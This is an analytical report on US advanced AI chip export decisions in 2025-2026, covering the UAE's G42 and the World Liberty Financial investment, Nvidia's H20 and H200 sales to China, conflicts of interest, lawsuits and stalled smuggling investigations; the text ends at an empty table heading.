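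GAO's 2025 review recommended that BIS plan its staffing, help the other departments see all the relevant information, consult them before changing conditions, and agree with them on written guidance. Commerce accepted all four recommendations but told GAO in December 2025 that it did not plan to respond further, and all four were still open in April 2026. GAO can publish its findings and repeat its recommendations, but it cannot make BIS change how it handles licenses, including the licenses for Emirati chip buyers that members of Congress have asked investigators to examine.

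## Chip exports to the United Arab Emirates

Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan is the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates and a brother of its president. He also controls G42, the country's leading AI company. In January 2025 another company he backs agreed to buy 49% of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency firm that members of the Trump and Witkoff families helped found. Over the next 18 months the Trump administration let G42 buy advanced American chips, at first under licenses and later without them. Democrats in Congress suspect that the investment helped G42 get the chips. The White House and World Liberty deny any conflict of interest, as IBTimes UK's *Trump Family's $500 Million Crypto Deal Faces Fresh Questions* (2026) reports.

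### G42 before 2025

American officials distrusted G42 because it had worked closely with Chinese companies, including Huawei, a telecom and chip maker under US sanctions. In October 2023 the United States began requiring licenses to export advanced AI chips to the Emirates and much of the rest of the Middle East, partly out of fear that China would obtain the chips or use them remotely. G42 said it would remove Huawei equipment and sell its Chinese investments. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 after talks with both governments about security terms. Three months later, two Republican House committee chairs still wanted an intelligence assessment of G42's Chinese ties before the partnership went further.

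In December 2024 Axios reported that the Biden administration had approved chip exports for a data center in the Emirates that Microsoft would run. Washington was therefore already willing to send chips there before Trump returned to office, but letting G42 own them was a bigger step than sending them to an American operator.

The intelligence concerns continued after the change of president. In August 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about a Wall Street Journal report on intercepted communications (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). According to the Journal, the communications revealed that China aimed to use its relationship with G42 to steal American technology. This doesn't show that G42 agreed to help.

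### The sequence of deals and decisions

| Date | Business deals | Chip decisions |
|---|---|---|
| January 16, 2025 | Aryam Investment 1, which Tahnoon backs, agrees to buy 49% of World Liberty for $500 million | |
| March 2025 | MGX announces a $2 billion investment in Binance, a crypto exchange | Tahnoon visits Washington and meets Trump |
| May 1, 2025 | World Liberty announces that MGX will pay Binance in USD1, World Liberty's digital dollar | |
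| May 13–15, 2025 | | BIS announces that it won't enforce Biden's worldwide AI framework, and the US and the Emirates announce an agreement on AI |
| October 2025 | | Bloomberg reports the first licenses for Nvidia sales under the agreement |
| November 2025 | | The Commerce Department approves up to 35,000 top Nvidia chips for G42, and as many for Humain, a Saudi state-backed company |
| January 31, 2026 | The Wall Street Journal reveals the sale of the 49% stake | |
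| July 10, 2026 | | BIS lets G42 and other named buyers receive chips without a license |

Aryam signed its deal four days before Trump's inauguration, but the public learned of it only a year later. Defense and Energy Department officials who worked on the Emirati chip decisions in 2025 probably didn't know that the buyer's chairman was also a business partner of the president's family, and so couldn't take this into account.

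In a letter asking the Commerce Department's inspector general to investigate, 15 Democrats wrote that Trump had approved the export of 500,000 chips in May 2025, including 100,000 for G42 (House Oversight Democrats, 2026). Reuters, their source for the G42 figure, had described those numbers as yearly amounts in a preliminary agreement. Most of the chips were to go to American companies operating in the Emirates. Actual approvals came later and were smaller. In November 2025, Commerce approved 35,000 chips for G42, about a third of its planned share for one year.

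### How the money moved

The Democrats' letter bases its account of the World Liberty payments on the Journal's reporting. Aryam initially paid $250 million. About $187 million of that went to Trump family entities, including one that Trump personally owns 70% of, and $31 million went to entities affiliated with Steve Witkoff, the president's Middle East envoy. If the 70% applied to the whole $187 million, Trump's own share would be about $131 million. Henderson (2026), in *Trump Crypto Lawsuit Targets $2B in UAE Deals*, reports that Warren puts Trump's windfall from the sale at $263 million, which is roughly what he would receive if the second half of the price were divided the same way.

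Eric Trump, the president's son, signed the agreement. According to the House Democrats, it gave G42's chief executive and general counsel two of the five seats on World Liberty's board, where Eric Trump and Witkoff's son Zach also sat. The two executives were also on the board of MGX.

The price of $500 million for half of World Liberty looks generous because the company had no product on the market when Aryam bought in, according to FintecDaily's *Circle 股东、孙宇晨先后起诉，特朗普家族加密生意 WLFI 争议不断* (2026). However, World Liberty had been selling its own crypto token since October 2024, and a famous name can attract customers to a crypto business. An investor might have paid for the name without expecting any official decision in return.

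In the Binance deal, MGX paid $2 billion for 2 billion USD1 and used them to buy its share of Binance. USD1 is a stablecoin, a digital token that its issuer promises to exchange for one dollar. World Liberty couldn't keep the $2 billion as profit, because it owes a dollar for every coin that a holder returns. Until then, it can invest the dollars and earn interest. At 4% a year, $2 billion would earn $80 million. The interest is a large private benefit, but it is wrong to describe the deal as a $2 billion payment to the Trump family. FintecDaily reports that Binance's chief executive, Richard Teng, has said that MGX chose to pay in USD1 and that Binance gave no special treatment.

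Trump reported more than $1.4 billion in crypto income for 2025, nearly $800 million of it tied to World Liberty, according to Henderson. In an interview after the November 2026 midterm elections, he said that he knew "nothing" about World Liberty, that his sons run the family business, and that every president faces conflicts of interest. Basis Desk's *Trump Defends World Liberty Financial Stake, Denies Role* (2026), an AI-written summary of a report by the crypto news site Decrypt, includes these answers and World Liberty's statement that neither Trump nor Witkoff had any part in the Aryam deal.

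Aryam's first payment did not depend on G42 getting chips, and nothing public shows that the second did. The investment therefore resembles the gifts in Malmendier and Schmidt's experiment, which swayed students who had nothing more to gain. It could also influence decisions because a family that wants more Emirati business has a reason to keep Emirati officials happy. Either effect would be much harder to prove than a payment that depended on the chips.

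### What the July 2026 rule allows

The July 2026 rule, published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, is narrower than many critics have suggested. They have described it as if it freed the whole country from export controls. Warren's letter, for example, refers to "sweeping, license-free access" for the Emirates.

US export regulations sort countries into groups. BIS took the Emirates out of two groups that face extra restrictions because of chemical, biological and missile risks, and put it into Country Group A:5, which includes close allies such as Britain and Australia. Exporters can ship many sensitive goods to A:5 countries under a license exception called Strategic Trade Authorization, including some military items, satellites and equipment for civil nuclear power. The Emirates is the only A:5 country for which BIS limited the exception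 to approved recipients.

BIS requires licenses for the most advanced chips only for certain country groups, including the missile group that the Emirates had just left. Without a separate clause, the move would have freed every Emirati buyer from this requirement. BIS added a clause that keeps the requirement for the Emirates and lists the buyers that are exempt.

| Buyer in the Emirates | Advanced AI chips | Other goods under the A:5 exception |
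|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No license | Allowed |
| G42 and Core42, its cloud computing company | No license until April 6, 2027 | Not included |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI | No license | Allowed |
| MGX | License needed, with "favorable" review | Not included |
| Everyone else, including other state-owned companies | License needed | Not included without BIS approval |

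Warren's letter also describes G42 as having license-free access to chips "and other sensitive U.S. technology", but G42's entry in the rule covers only chips and related computing items. Approved buyers are still subject to restrictions on how the goods will be used and by whom, such as the rules on blacklisted companies. BIS expects the rule to reduce license applications by only about 50 a year, but one application can cover thousands of chips, so this number is a poor measure of how much hardware the rule frees from licensing.

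The rule sets no limit on how many chips an approved buyer can receive. Under the preliminary plan of 2025, G42 would have received up to 100,000 chips a year. For the nine months until its approval expires, G42's purchases are limited by its budget, its electricity supply and how many chips Nvidia and other makers can deliver. Chips that arrive before April 2027 will remain in the Emirates afterwards.

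In its explanation of the rule, BIS wrote that if the two Emirati companies "fail to become U.S. companies" by April 6, 2027, they must apply again to keep their approval. This condition isn't in the binding text, which only sets the approval to end on that date unless BIS gives notice otherwise. BIS didn't define becoming a US company, which could mean moving the headquarters, registering a new parent company in Delaware or selling control to American shareholders. Only a sale would necessarily change whether Tahnoon gains from the chips. BIS could also approve the companies again if they miss the deadline, so it is weaker than it appears.

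Other companies can ask to join the list. The Commerce Secretary decides within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The rule doesn't mention the Defense or Energy departments at this step, although both review ordinary licenses. Once a company is on the list, nobody reviews its individual chip purchases in advance. A single decision involving three senior appointees therefore replaces the layers of review that might have caught a biased judgment.

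BIS gave no reasons for choosing these eight American firms. The list leaves out other large chip buyers, such as Anthropic and the cloud company CoreWeave, which would have to apply. Naming companies in a rule gives officials much more room for favoritism than setting a technical standard that any company can meet.

### Ethics questions about Witkoff and Sacks

The criminal conflict-of-interest law exempts the president but not his advisers, and Democrats have questioned two advisers' roles in the chip agreement.

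Witkoff co-founded World Liberty with the Trump family in 2024. As envoy, he received briefings on the Emirati chip plan and argued for it, according to New York Times reporting cited in a letter from Warren and Senator Chris Murphy (Office of Senator Warren, 2025). World Liberty said in May 2025 that he was "fully divesting", and the White House said months later that he was still divesting.

The senators found three problems with Witkoff's financial disclosure form, which he filed in August 2025. No ethics official had signed it by November, after the 60-day deadline for review. It listed his appointment date as June 30, though he had been negotiating for the administration since early that year. It also listed World Liberty as one of many investments inside a holding company worth more than $50 million, but did not show how much of it he still owned. Almost two dozen other forms in the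 White House's database also lacked an ethics official's signature. An unsigned form can mean that a review is unfinished, so the missing signature doesn't prove that Witkoff broke a rule. But the public couldn't tell from the form whether he had an interest in World Liberty while he worked on the chips.

Even if he did, section 208 might not have covered his work on the chips. Warren and Murphy asked the White House whether MGX's use of the stablecoin and the chip agreement were parts of the same "particular matter". If they were separate, Witkoff could argue that the chip agreement had no direct effect on World Liberty's value. His adult son's role wouldn't bring the agreement under section 208 either. The law therefore doesn't clearly make it a crime for an official to negotiate with a government whose security chief is investing in the official's family company.

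David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became the White House adviser on AI and crypto, helped negotiate the chip agreement. The White House gave him two ethics waivers in 2025, one for crypto and one for AI. According to the crypto waiver, he and his firm, Craft Ventures, had sold more than $200 million of crypto-related investments. The New York Times later counted at least 449 AI-related investments that he still held. His spokeswoman called the allegation of a conflict of interest false and said that his government work had cost him money.

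A waiver makes participation lawful, but it can't remove the kind of unnoticed bias seen in the valuation experiments. The people who judged Sacks's remaining interests acceptable also worked for the president he was advising.

Sacks also defended the policy publicly. He said that if the United States refused to sell chips to friendly countries, Huawei would supply them, and that smuggling was a manageable risk because a server rack weighs about two tons and inspectors can count racks. His point about smuggling addresses the physical removal of chips but not their remote use by Chinese companies, which is the subject of BIS's November 2026 rule.

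### The government's reasons

BIS's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) justifies the July rule by the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner, its support for Operation Epic Fury (the 2026 American campaign against Iran), and its promise to match its AI investments at home with investments in American data centers. According to the rule, the UAE also has a working export control system, and a BIS officer stationed there checks on shipments.

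The Biden administration granted the defense status in September 2024, so close relations with the Emirates predate the World Liberty investment. The Journal also linked the July 2026 decision to the war in a headline describing the chips as a reward for Emirati support. But the May 2025 agreement came before the war. Trade and investment can explain that agreement, since Trump was then seeking large Gulf investments in the United States. It can also be explained by a wish to undo Biden's restrictions, and BIS dropped the AI framework for every country, not only the Emirates.

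Warren objected to the security case as well as the payments. She wrote that the Emirates are the only country in group A:5 that belongs to none of the international agreements under which governments coordinate export controls. The rule's table of country groups shows no mark for the Emirates in the columns for those agreements. Warren also called the country a leading transit point for goods diverted to China and the Middle East. Politico reported in July 2026 that career staff had warned of major security risks and advised against the change, and that the White House went ahead. Appointees may lawfully overrule staff, and they might have given more weight to the Emirati role in the war than licensing specialists would.

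IANS's *US Senate Democrats allege UAE investments influenced Trump policy* (2026) describes a broader accusation that the Emirates received a series of favorable decisions after investing in World Liberty. The New York Times investigated the chip and Binance deals in 2025 and found no evidence that anyone had explicitly offered one in return for the other. No later report has established such an exchange.

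The president had a conflict of interest because his family was receiving money from the chairman of a chip buyer while his administration decided what that buyer could have. The White House denies this, saying that his children manage his assets. That arrangement might reduce his knowledge of the business, but he still benefits from its profits.

### How much the timing proves

Bayes' rule shows how much a sequence of events should change an observer's mind. For illustration, suppose an observer starts with a 20% suspicion that the World Liberty investment improperly influenced the administration. Suppose the administration would approve the chips with 90% probability if improperly influenced and 60% probability if not.

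Suppose 200 of 1,000 administrations like this one are under improper influence, and 180 of those approve the chip exports. Of the other 800, 480 also approve. Then 180 of the 660 approvals come from administrations under improper influence, so an approval raises the probability of improper influence from 20% to about 27%. At the same approval rates, a starting probability of 5% would rise to about 7%, and one of 50% would rise to 60%.

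The approval raises the suspicion of improper influence only slightly because it was likely anyway. The Biden administration had already allowed chip exports to a Microsoft data center in the Emirates, and Trump's advisers wanted to sell more abroad. Approval probably became even more likely after the Emirates supported the war with Iran. If the chance of approval without improper influence were 85% instead of 60%, the approval would raise the 20% suspicion only to 21%.

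Other facts could change this estimate much more. Each row of the next table starts from 27% and adds one possible finding, again with invented probabilities.

| Possible finding | Chance with improper influence | Chance without it | Suspicion afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS names G42 in the rule | 95% | 85% | 30% |
| BIS refuses an equally safe Emirati company that has no tie to Tahnoon | 50% | 10% | 65% |
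| Saudi buyers get the same terms | 35% | 70% | 16% |
| Saudi buyers get worse terms | 65% | 30% | 45% |
| Appointees overrule staff, which they rarely do in similar cases | 80% | 10% | 75% |
| Appointees overrule staff, which they often do in similar cases | 80% | 70% | 30% |

The rows shouldn't simply be combined, because one cause can produce several of the findings. For example, a president who wants to reward a wartime partner would give the Emirates better terms than Saudi Arabia and overrule staff to do it.

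The comparison with Saudi Arabia gives mixed evidence. In November 2025 Humain received approval for as many chips as G42, which suggests that the administration was opening chip sales to the Gulf in general. In July 2026 BIS moved only the Emirates into the favored group. That might be because the two countries supported the war to different degrees, or because of the World Liberty stake. Saudi Arabia is also an imperfect comparison, because the president's family has business there too. Its sovereign wealth fund invested $2 billion in the firm of his son-in-law, Jared Kushner. A better comparison would be a country that bought chips, helped in the war and had no business with the family.

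Tahnoon controls or chairs all three Emirati companies named in the rule. This looks suspicious, but G42 would be an obvious choice whatever the motive because it leads the country's AI industry. The promise to MGX is harder to explain this way because MGX is an investment fund, though it also finances data centers. The most useful evidence would be a list of the other Emirati companies that asked for approval, with the reasons BIS gave for its answers, but no such list is public.

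Nobody has published how often appointees overrule BIS staff either. But White House involvement in chip policy isn't unusual. Trump announced the H200 sales to China, and the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the remote-access rule. If appointees overrule staff about as often when the president's family has no business with the buyer, Politico's report adds little to the suspicion. An auditor with access to BIS files could answer this within months by counting the overruled recommendations for a few dozen countries.

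### Inquiries and lawsuits as of December 2026

Democrats began asking for investigations before the stake in World Liberty became public. In September 2025, Warren and Senator Elissa Slotkin wrote to the inspectors general of the Commerce and State departments and to the Office of Government Ethics, which oversees ethics rules for the executive branch. In their February 2026 letter, House Democrats asked the Commerce inspector general whether Tahnoon's stake had influenced the licenses, whether the decision came from the White House, whether BIS had sent the applications to the other departments in time, and whether any official had objected. No findings have become public.

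In an August 2026 letter, Warren asked Lutnick seven questions about the July rule, including whether the Defense, Energy and State departments had analyzed the risks. Democrats, then in the minority, couldn't compel answers. Republicans lost both chambers of Congress in the November elections (CBS News, *60 Minutes Transcript*, 2026), so Democrats will be able to issue subpoenas from January 2027. Warren is the senior Democrat on the committee that oversees BIS and is in line to chair it.

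Representative Robert Garcia, who is due to chair the House Oversight Committee, has already told 13 people in writing to preserve their records. They include Eric Trump and Donald Trump Jr., over their stakes in World Liberty, and Kushner, over investments from Middle Eastern states (NPR, *House Democrat warns 13 Trump allies to save their records*, 2026). Garcia called the letters "just the beginning" (Allen, *House Dems prepare for broad Trump family probe*, 2026). Democrats had promised such inquiries since the summer, when Trump's disclosure of $2.2 billion in income came out (Deese, *Democrats prepare Trump financial investigations after $2.2 billion disclosure*, 2026).

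The White House is likely to resist investigation by House Democrats. NPR reports that White House counsel Will Scharf warned Garcia on November 9 that such efforts might "cross the line into blatant criminality". Legal experts broadly disputed this, citing Congress's power of oversight. A White House spokeswoman called the planned inquiries a sham. The same House committee subpoenaed financial records from Trump's accounting firm in 2019, during his first term, but did not reach a settlement to obtain some of them until 2022. A similar delay would last beyond his current term.

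The main lawsuit relies on the Constitution's ban on payments from foreign states. On October 22, 2026, J. Benjamin Greenberg sued Trump, World Liberty and Witkoff in federal court in Washington. Greenberg is a shareholder of Circle, whose stablecoin competes with USD1, and he sued on its behalf, but Circle says it didn't start or approve the case. Greenberg wants the court to declare the profits unconstitutional, recover the money and make Trump disclose other crypto payments from foreign governments. In Henderson's report, World Liberty says that it complies with all US laws and that none of its staff work for the government. The White House hadn't commented when Greenberg filed the suit.

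The suit faces several obstacles. Trump wasn't president when Aryam signed, so Greenberg relies on payouts that he alleges Trump received after taking office. He must also show that the Emirati state, and not just a private investor, made the payments. FintecDaily notes that one large order for USD1 doesn't by itself prove that Circle lost business. Lawsuits over foreign payments to Trump's hotels during his first term ended without a final judgment because the Supreme Court had them dismissed after he left office. CREW, a watchdog group that brought one of those suits, argues in *Donald Trump's violations of the Constitution's Emoluments Clauses* (2026) that he is violating the emoluments ban again.

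In a separate case, Justin Sun, a crypto entrepreneur, has asked a federal court to penalize World Liberty for delays in disclosing its Emirati owners. World Liberty calls his legal moves a publicity stunt, according to Basis Desk. The case could reveal documents about who knew of the Aryam deal and when, which would help test Trump's and Witkoff's denials.

Neither lawsuit depends on why the administration approved the chips. Greenberg can win without proving that Trump did anything in return, because the constitutional ban covers the payment itself. A bribery prosecution would require proof of an exchange, and the investigators who would have to find that proof work for the Justice Department, which answers to the president.

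## Chip sales to China and the enforcement of export controls

The president owns shares in Nvidia, which sells the chips, whereas in the Emirati case his family did business with a chip buyer. The US government also takes a cut of some sales to China, and Nvidia has lobbied openly for them. Former officials say that Commerce Department leaders held up investigations into smuggled chips.

### The H20 and the H200

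Nvidia designed the H20 chip for China after US rules of October 2023 barred sales of its better chips there. On April 9, 2025, NPR reported that the White House had shelved a plan to restrict the H20 after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, attended a $1-million-a-head dinner at Trump's Mar-a-Lago club. The same day, the government told Nvidia that it would need a license for the chip. Sales stopped, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge.

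| Date | Chip decisions and deliveries | Contact and money around that time |
|---|---|---|
| April 9, 2025 | The government requires licenses for the H20 | Huang had attended the Mar-a-Lago dinner days earlier |
| July 2025 | Nvidia says the government will grant H20 licenses | Huang met Trump a few days earlier |
| August 2025 | H20 licensing begins | Nvidia and its rival AMD agree to pay the government 15% of the revenue |
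| December 8, 2025 | Trump announces H200 sales in return for 25% | Huang had met Trump on December 3 |
| January 2026 | BIS publishes the H200 rule | Trump's accounts had bought up to $1 million of Nvidia stock a week earlier |
| August 2026 | The first H200 chips reach China | Trump's accounts buy up to $1.6 million of Nvidia stock and sell up to $1 million |

Huang met Trump shortly before both decisions to allow chip sales, but also shortly before the decision to block them, so the meetings alone are weak evidence of his influence. Trade talks are another possible explanation. In July 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the H20 licenses to an agreement under which China would resume exports of rare-earth magnets.

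The H200 was a much bigger concession, with nearly seven times the H20's total processing performance, the measure that BIS uses. According to a column by Imran Khalid in Foreign Policy In Focus, Chinese regulators cleared three companies in January 2026 to buy more than 400,000 H200s, and the United States began issuing licenses in February. The first chips did not arrive until August, when ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000.

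### The government's cut

The payments to the government raise legal questions unrelated to officials' own finances. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids fees for considering a license application. Nvidia said in August 2025 that officials expected the government to receive 15% or more of its H20 revenue but had published no regulation requiring it. In January 2026, the administration imposed a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips entering the United States, including the H200. The H200 is made in Taiwan and has to pass through an American laboratory before going to China, so the government can collect the money as an import tax.

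If the chips cost $25,000 each, a 25% share of sales would bring in $125 million on 20,000 deliveries and $5.5 billion on 880,000.

Nvidia's payments to the government can distort a security review even if every official is honest. In the cut-off model, suppose that a sale brings the country a benefit of 100, including Nvidia's profit, and that Nvidia pays 25 of that to the government. The country still gains only 100, because the 25 has moved from Nvidia's shareholders to the Treasury. An official who counts the payment as an extra benefit will value the sale at 125 and accept a 12.5% risk of misuse instead of 10%, as the official with the private gain did in the original example. If the Chinese buyer bears the cost through a higher price, the payment is a real gain to the country, but it doesn't make the chips less dangerous.

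Officials cannot recuse themselves from the government's interest in revenue from chip sales. Having different people assess the security risk and negotiate the payment would help, but Trump announced his approval of H200 sales to China and the government's 25% share of the revenue together.

### Nvidia's lobbying and donations

Nvidia's reported spending on federal lobbying rose from $640,000 in 2024 to several million dollars in 2025. Its main argument is that AI developers everywhere should build on American chips, because Chinese developers would otherwise use Huawei's. At a Senate hearing on December 3, 2026, Huang argued that American companies should be able to sell older generations of chips abroad if the government allows it (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Katie Britt, a Republican senator, called that position "totally unacceptable". This is ordinary lobbying,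 which can persuade officials to approve sales whether or not they gain anything personally.

Nvidia also gave $1 million to Trump's 2025 inauguration and, according to The New York Times, gave money for his new White House ballroom. These gifts didn't go to Trump's own accounts. In the tariff study by Fotak and colleagues, inauguration donors won no more exemptions than other companies. Huang's access to the president was probably worth more to Nvidia than either gift, but any president might want to hear from the head of the world's most valuable company.

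### The president's Nvidia shares

Trump's Nvidia shares are a clear private interest. They were worth between $615,000 and $1.3 million at the end of 2024, according to a Washington Post review described in EconoTimes' *Disclosure Review Suggests Trump Held Up to $62 Million in Nvidia Stock* (2026). A year later they were worth at least $12 million, according to ABC News' *Trump owned at least $12 million in Nvidia stock* (2026). The share price rose by only about 40% in 2025, so most of the increase must have come from new purchases. The Post estimates that the shares were worth $13 million to $62 million at the end of August 2026. His holding grew while his administration was deciding on the H20 and the H200.

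The White House told ABC News that outside institutions manage the accounts, that computer models copy indexes such as the Schwab 1000, and that neither Trump nor his family can influence any trade. The size of the Nvidia holding is compatible with copying an index. If Nvidia makes up 8% of such an index, a stake of $13 million to $62 million would fit a portfolio of about $160 million to $775 million.

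Richard Painter, the chief White House ethics lawyer under President George W. Bush, told Mollman (2026, *Trump Discloses Hundreds of Stock Trades, Including Nvidia, SpaceX*) that outside management of Trump's stocks may ease concerns about trading on government secrets but does nothing about conflicts of interest. Trump told CBS that he has "no idea what the hell they're buying", but his disclosure forms list the shares. The criminal conflict-of-interest law exempts him, although the Office of Government Ethics has long advised presidents to act as if it applied. Any other official with more than $15,000 of Nvidia stock would normally need a waiver to rule on an Nvidia license.

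Senator Warren's office (2026) published a letter in August from senators about trades made shortly before favorable decisions. On January 6, 2026, a week before the H200 rule, Trump's accounts bought up to $1 million of Nvidia stock and up to $100,000 of AMD stock. They bought at least $1 million more of Nvidia stock on February 10, the same day Vice President JD Vance announced approval for 41,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips for a data center in Armenia. NOTUS's *Trump Bought Corporations' Stock as His Administration Boosted Their Business* (2026) had reported the February purchase in May and valued it at $1 million to $5 million.

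The January purchase is weak evidence of trading on secrets, because Trump had announced the H200 policy a month earlier. Coincidences are also likely with so much trading. ABC News counted more than three dozen Nvidia trades in the accounts from January to September 2026. If 36 trades had fallen at random over those 39 weeks, about 60% of the weeks would have contained at least one. The number of trades also makes it hard to rule out trading on secrets, especially since the forms give only ranges for the trades' values. For September, Reuters counted Nvidia purchases of up to $265,000 (BNN Bloomberg, *Trump bought up to US$265,000 of Nvidia stock in September, disclosure shows*, 2026), while Mollman counted up to $380,000.

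The shares gave Trump little to gain from the China decision itself. Nvidia was worth $5.8 trillion in early October 2026. If access to China added $50 billion to that value, a holding of $13 million to $62 million would gain about $110,000 to $530,000. For that gain to raise the cut-off by a quarter on a sale worth $50 billion to the country, Trump would have to value a dollar of his own as much as $20,000 or more of public money. Some corrupt officials have given up that much public money for each dollar they gained, but trade policy and Nvidia's arguments explain the decision more easily. The holding could still have made him more optimistic about Nvidia without any calculation, as happened to the advisers in the valuation experiments when they were given a role on one side of a deal.

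Congress oversees export controls, and some members or their spouses have invested in Nvidia. According to NOTUS, Democratic representative Cleo Fields bought at least $4 million of its stock during 2025, and Nancy Pelosi's husband bought $250,000 to $500,000 in January of that year. Pelosi's spokesman said that she owns no stocks and had no knowledge of the transactions.

### The released license records

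Federal law normally keeps license applications secret, but it lets the chairs of certain committees release them. On November 19, 2026, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published records on AI chips for China. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026) says companies had asked to sell 3.4 million chips and BIS had approved more than 879,000.

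The total of more than 879,000 AI chips for China counts approvals, not sales. The records cover December 2025 to May 2026 and mark the entries "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). The 20,000 chips that Khalid says arrived in August equal about 2% of the total.

The figure also covers all approved Chinese buyers, not only those the Pentagon links to China's military. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) puts Tencent's share at 150,000 chips and Alibaba's at 75,000, together about a quarter of the total. Both are on the Pentagon's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies, along with two other approved buyers, Baidu and BYD. Tencent and Alibaba deny being military companies. Tencent had been on the list since January 2025, but some buyers were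 added only after BIS had approved their licenses, so reviewers couldn't have refused those licenses because of the listing. The listing mainly restricts Pentagon contracts and doesn't by itself forbid exports.

The committee also says Nvidia asked to rely on "possible chip-smuggling fronts" for some of its sales to Chinese companies. Nvidia says it complies with export controls.

BIS approved about a quarter of the chips that companies asked for, but this share can't be compared with the approval rates in the tariff studies, since some of the other requests may have been pending or withdrawn. The speed of the approvals is more suggestive. BIS approved the 880,000 chips within six months, while 31% of the companies in a US-China Business Council survey had applications that had waited one to two years. The council represents exporters and wants faster licensing, but the difference still fits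 the theory that influence works by directing officials' attention, whether through lobbying or through a president who has made the sales a priority.

### Megaspeed

The license records cover only sales that needed a license. Until November 2026, an exporter didn't normally need one to send Nvidia's best chips to a company in Singapore, unless the company or its parent had its headquarters in China or another arms-embargoed country. So Megaspeed, a Singapore company, could buy Nvidia chips without any official first deciding whether it should have them. According to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), its chief executive, Alice Huang, reportedly helped arrange $12 billion in deals with Nvidia, and some of the chips may have gone to China. Megaspeed denied breaking US export rules when questions about it became public in 2025.

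The Departments of Commerce and Justice (2026) published a joint statement on the case on November 16. Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025, its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean police carried out an on-site check and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in the criminal investigation.

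This is strong evidence that Commerce did not simply ignore Megaspeed. The main steps went beyond paperwork and happened under Lutnick, who took office in February 2025. But the statement announces no charges against the company 17 months after the check. That is not unusual in a criminal case that spans several countries, but it is also consistent with a case that has slowed down. Senior Democrats on two House committees asked Lutnick to provide records by December 1 showing whether Nvidia had contacted the investigators and whether the inquiry had stopped, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

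### Jensen Huang's resignation and return

Jensen Huang resigned on November 12, 2026, after reports of extramarital affairs, including one with Alice Huang. US officials reportedly suspect her of links to Chinese intelligence. In his *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) to the Senate, he admitted being unfaithful to his wife. He said that he had never given Alice Huang confidential information, hadn't thought she was a spy, and hadn't believed Megaspeed was diverting chips.

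If the reports are accurate, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had a personal reason to trust a customer that no government had screened. Conflict-of-interest law covers officials, so it didn't require him to tell anyone. At the hearing he said he "did not volunteer" his affairs to the board. Nvidia has difficulty controlling smuggling because much of it happens after the company has sold its chips to computer makers. Huang told the senators he believed smugglers were sending computers with Nvidia chips to China, and that the end users are in effect "not my customers", which makes them hard to identify. Nvidia has developed software to help locate its chips, though he said some customers and countries might not accept it.

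*Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, days after the resignation, Nvidia's chair said the board "does not intend" to bring Huang back. On November 22 Trump publicly called for Huang's return, and the board reinstated him the next day. "I convinced them. I made the deal," Trump told CNBC. Huang later testified that Trump had called him twice while he was out of the job. He also said that Vance had offered to have officials reassure the board.

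Nvidia's shares rose by more than 30% that day and recovered nearly all their losses. If Trump's accounts held $13 million to $62 million of the stock before it fell, the rebound restored about $3 million to $14 million of their value. That is many times what he might have gained from the China decision. But the S&P 500 also rose by more than 4%, so even a president with no shares would have had a strong reason to want Huang back.

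More troubling, Trump's support for Huang might affect investigators. *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026) reports that Trump called Huang a "National Treasure", said the attorney general had confirmed there was no evidence of unlawful conduct, and told Nvidia to continue its own investigation into its export compliance. A Justice Department official told Newsweek on December 3 that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. That may be correct, but department staff were still investigating one of Nvidia's customers when Trump publicly cleared Huang, and they knew which result he would welcome. The New York Times reported that officials had told Trump in 2025 about Huang's relationship and the suspicions about Alice Huang. On November 9, 2026, Trump said he was "amazed" by the allegations.

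### Investigations that may have stalled

CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026) reported on December 3 that Commerce investigators, frustrated by interference, had begun taking cases to the FBI. Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026) quotes the report as saying that dozens of investigations into Nvidia chips allegedly sent to China "ground virtually to a halt" in 2025. A former official told CBS that "cases died inside Commerce". Earlier, CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (2026) reported similar complaints from other former employees.

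The joint statement, by contrast, credits the department's work under Lutnick and says that under Trump the government has charged 17 people, in six investigations, over the alleged smuggling of billions of dollars' worth of chips. Lutnick is due to testify in the Senate on December 17, and the Banking Committee has authorized a subpoena in case he doesn't appear.

Both accounts could be partly true, since prosecutors can bring six strong cases while dozens of others wait. If investigators did take cases to the FBI, some of the 17 charges may have come from cases they moved out of Commerce. Publishing where each of the six investigations began would show whether any did.

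The statement also says that Commerce has raised penalties across all export control cases eighteen-fold compared with the Biden administration, but it gives no amounts. BIS fined the disk-drive maker Seagate $300 million in 2023, so an eighteen-fold rise in total penalties would mean more than $5.4 billion, while a rise in the average or typical penalty could involve much less. Higher penalties increase deterrence only if the chance of punishment doesn't fall as fast. A $10 million fine with an 18% chance of punishment costs a smuggler $1.8 million on average, and so does a $180 million fine with a 1% chance.

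| Claim | Status on December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|
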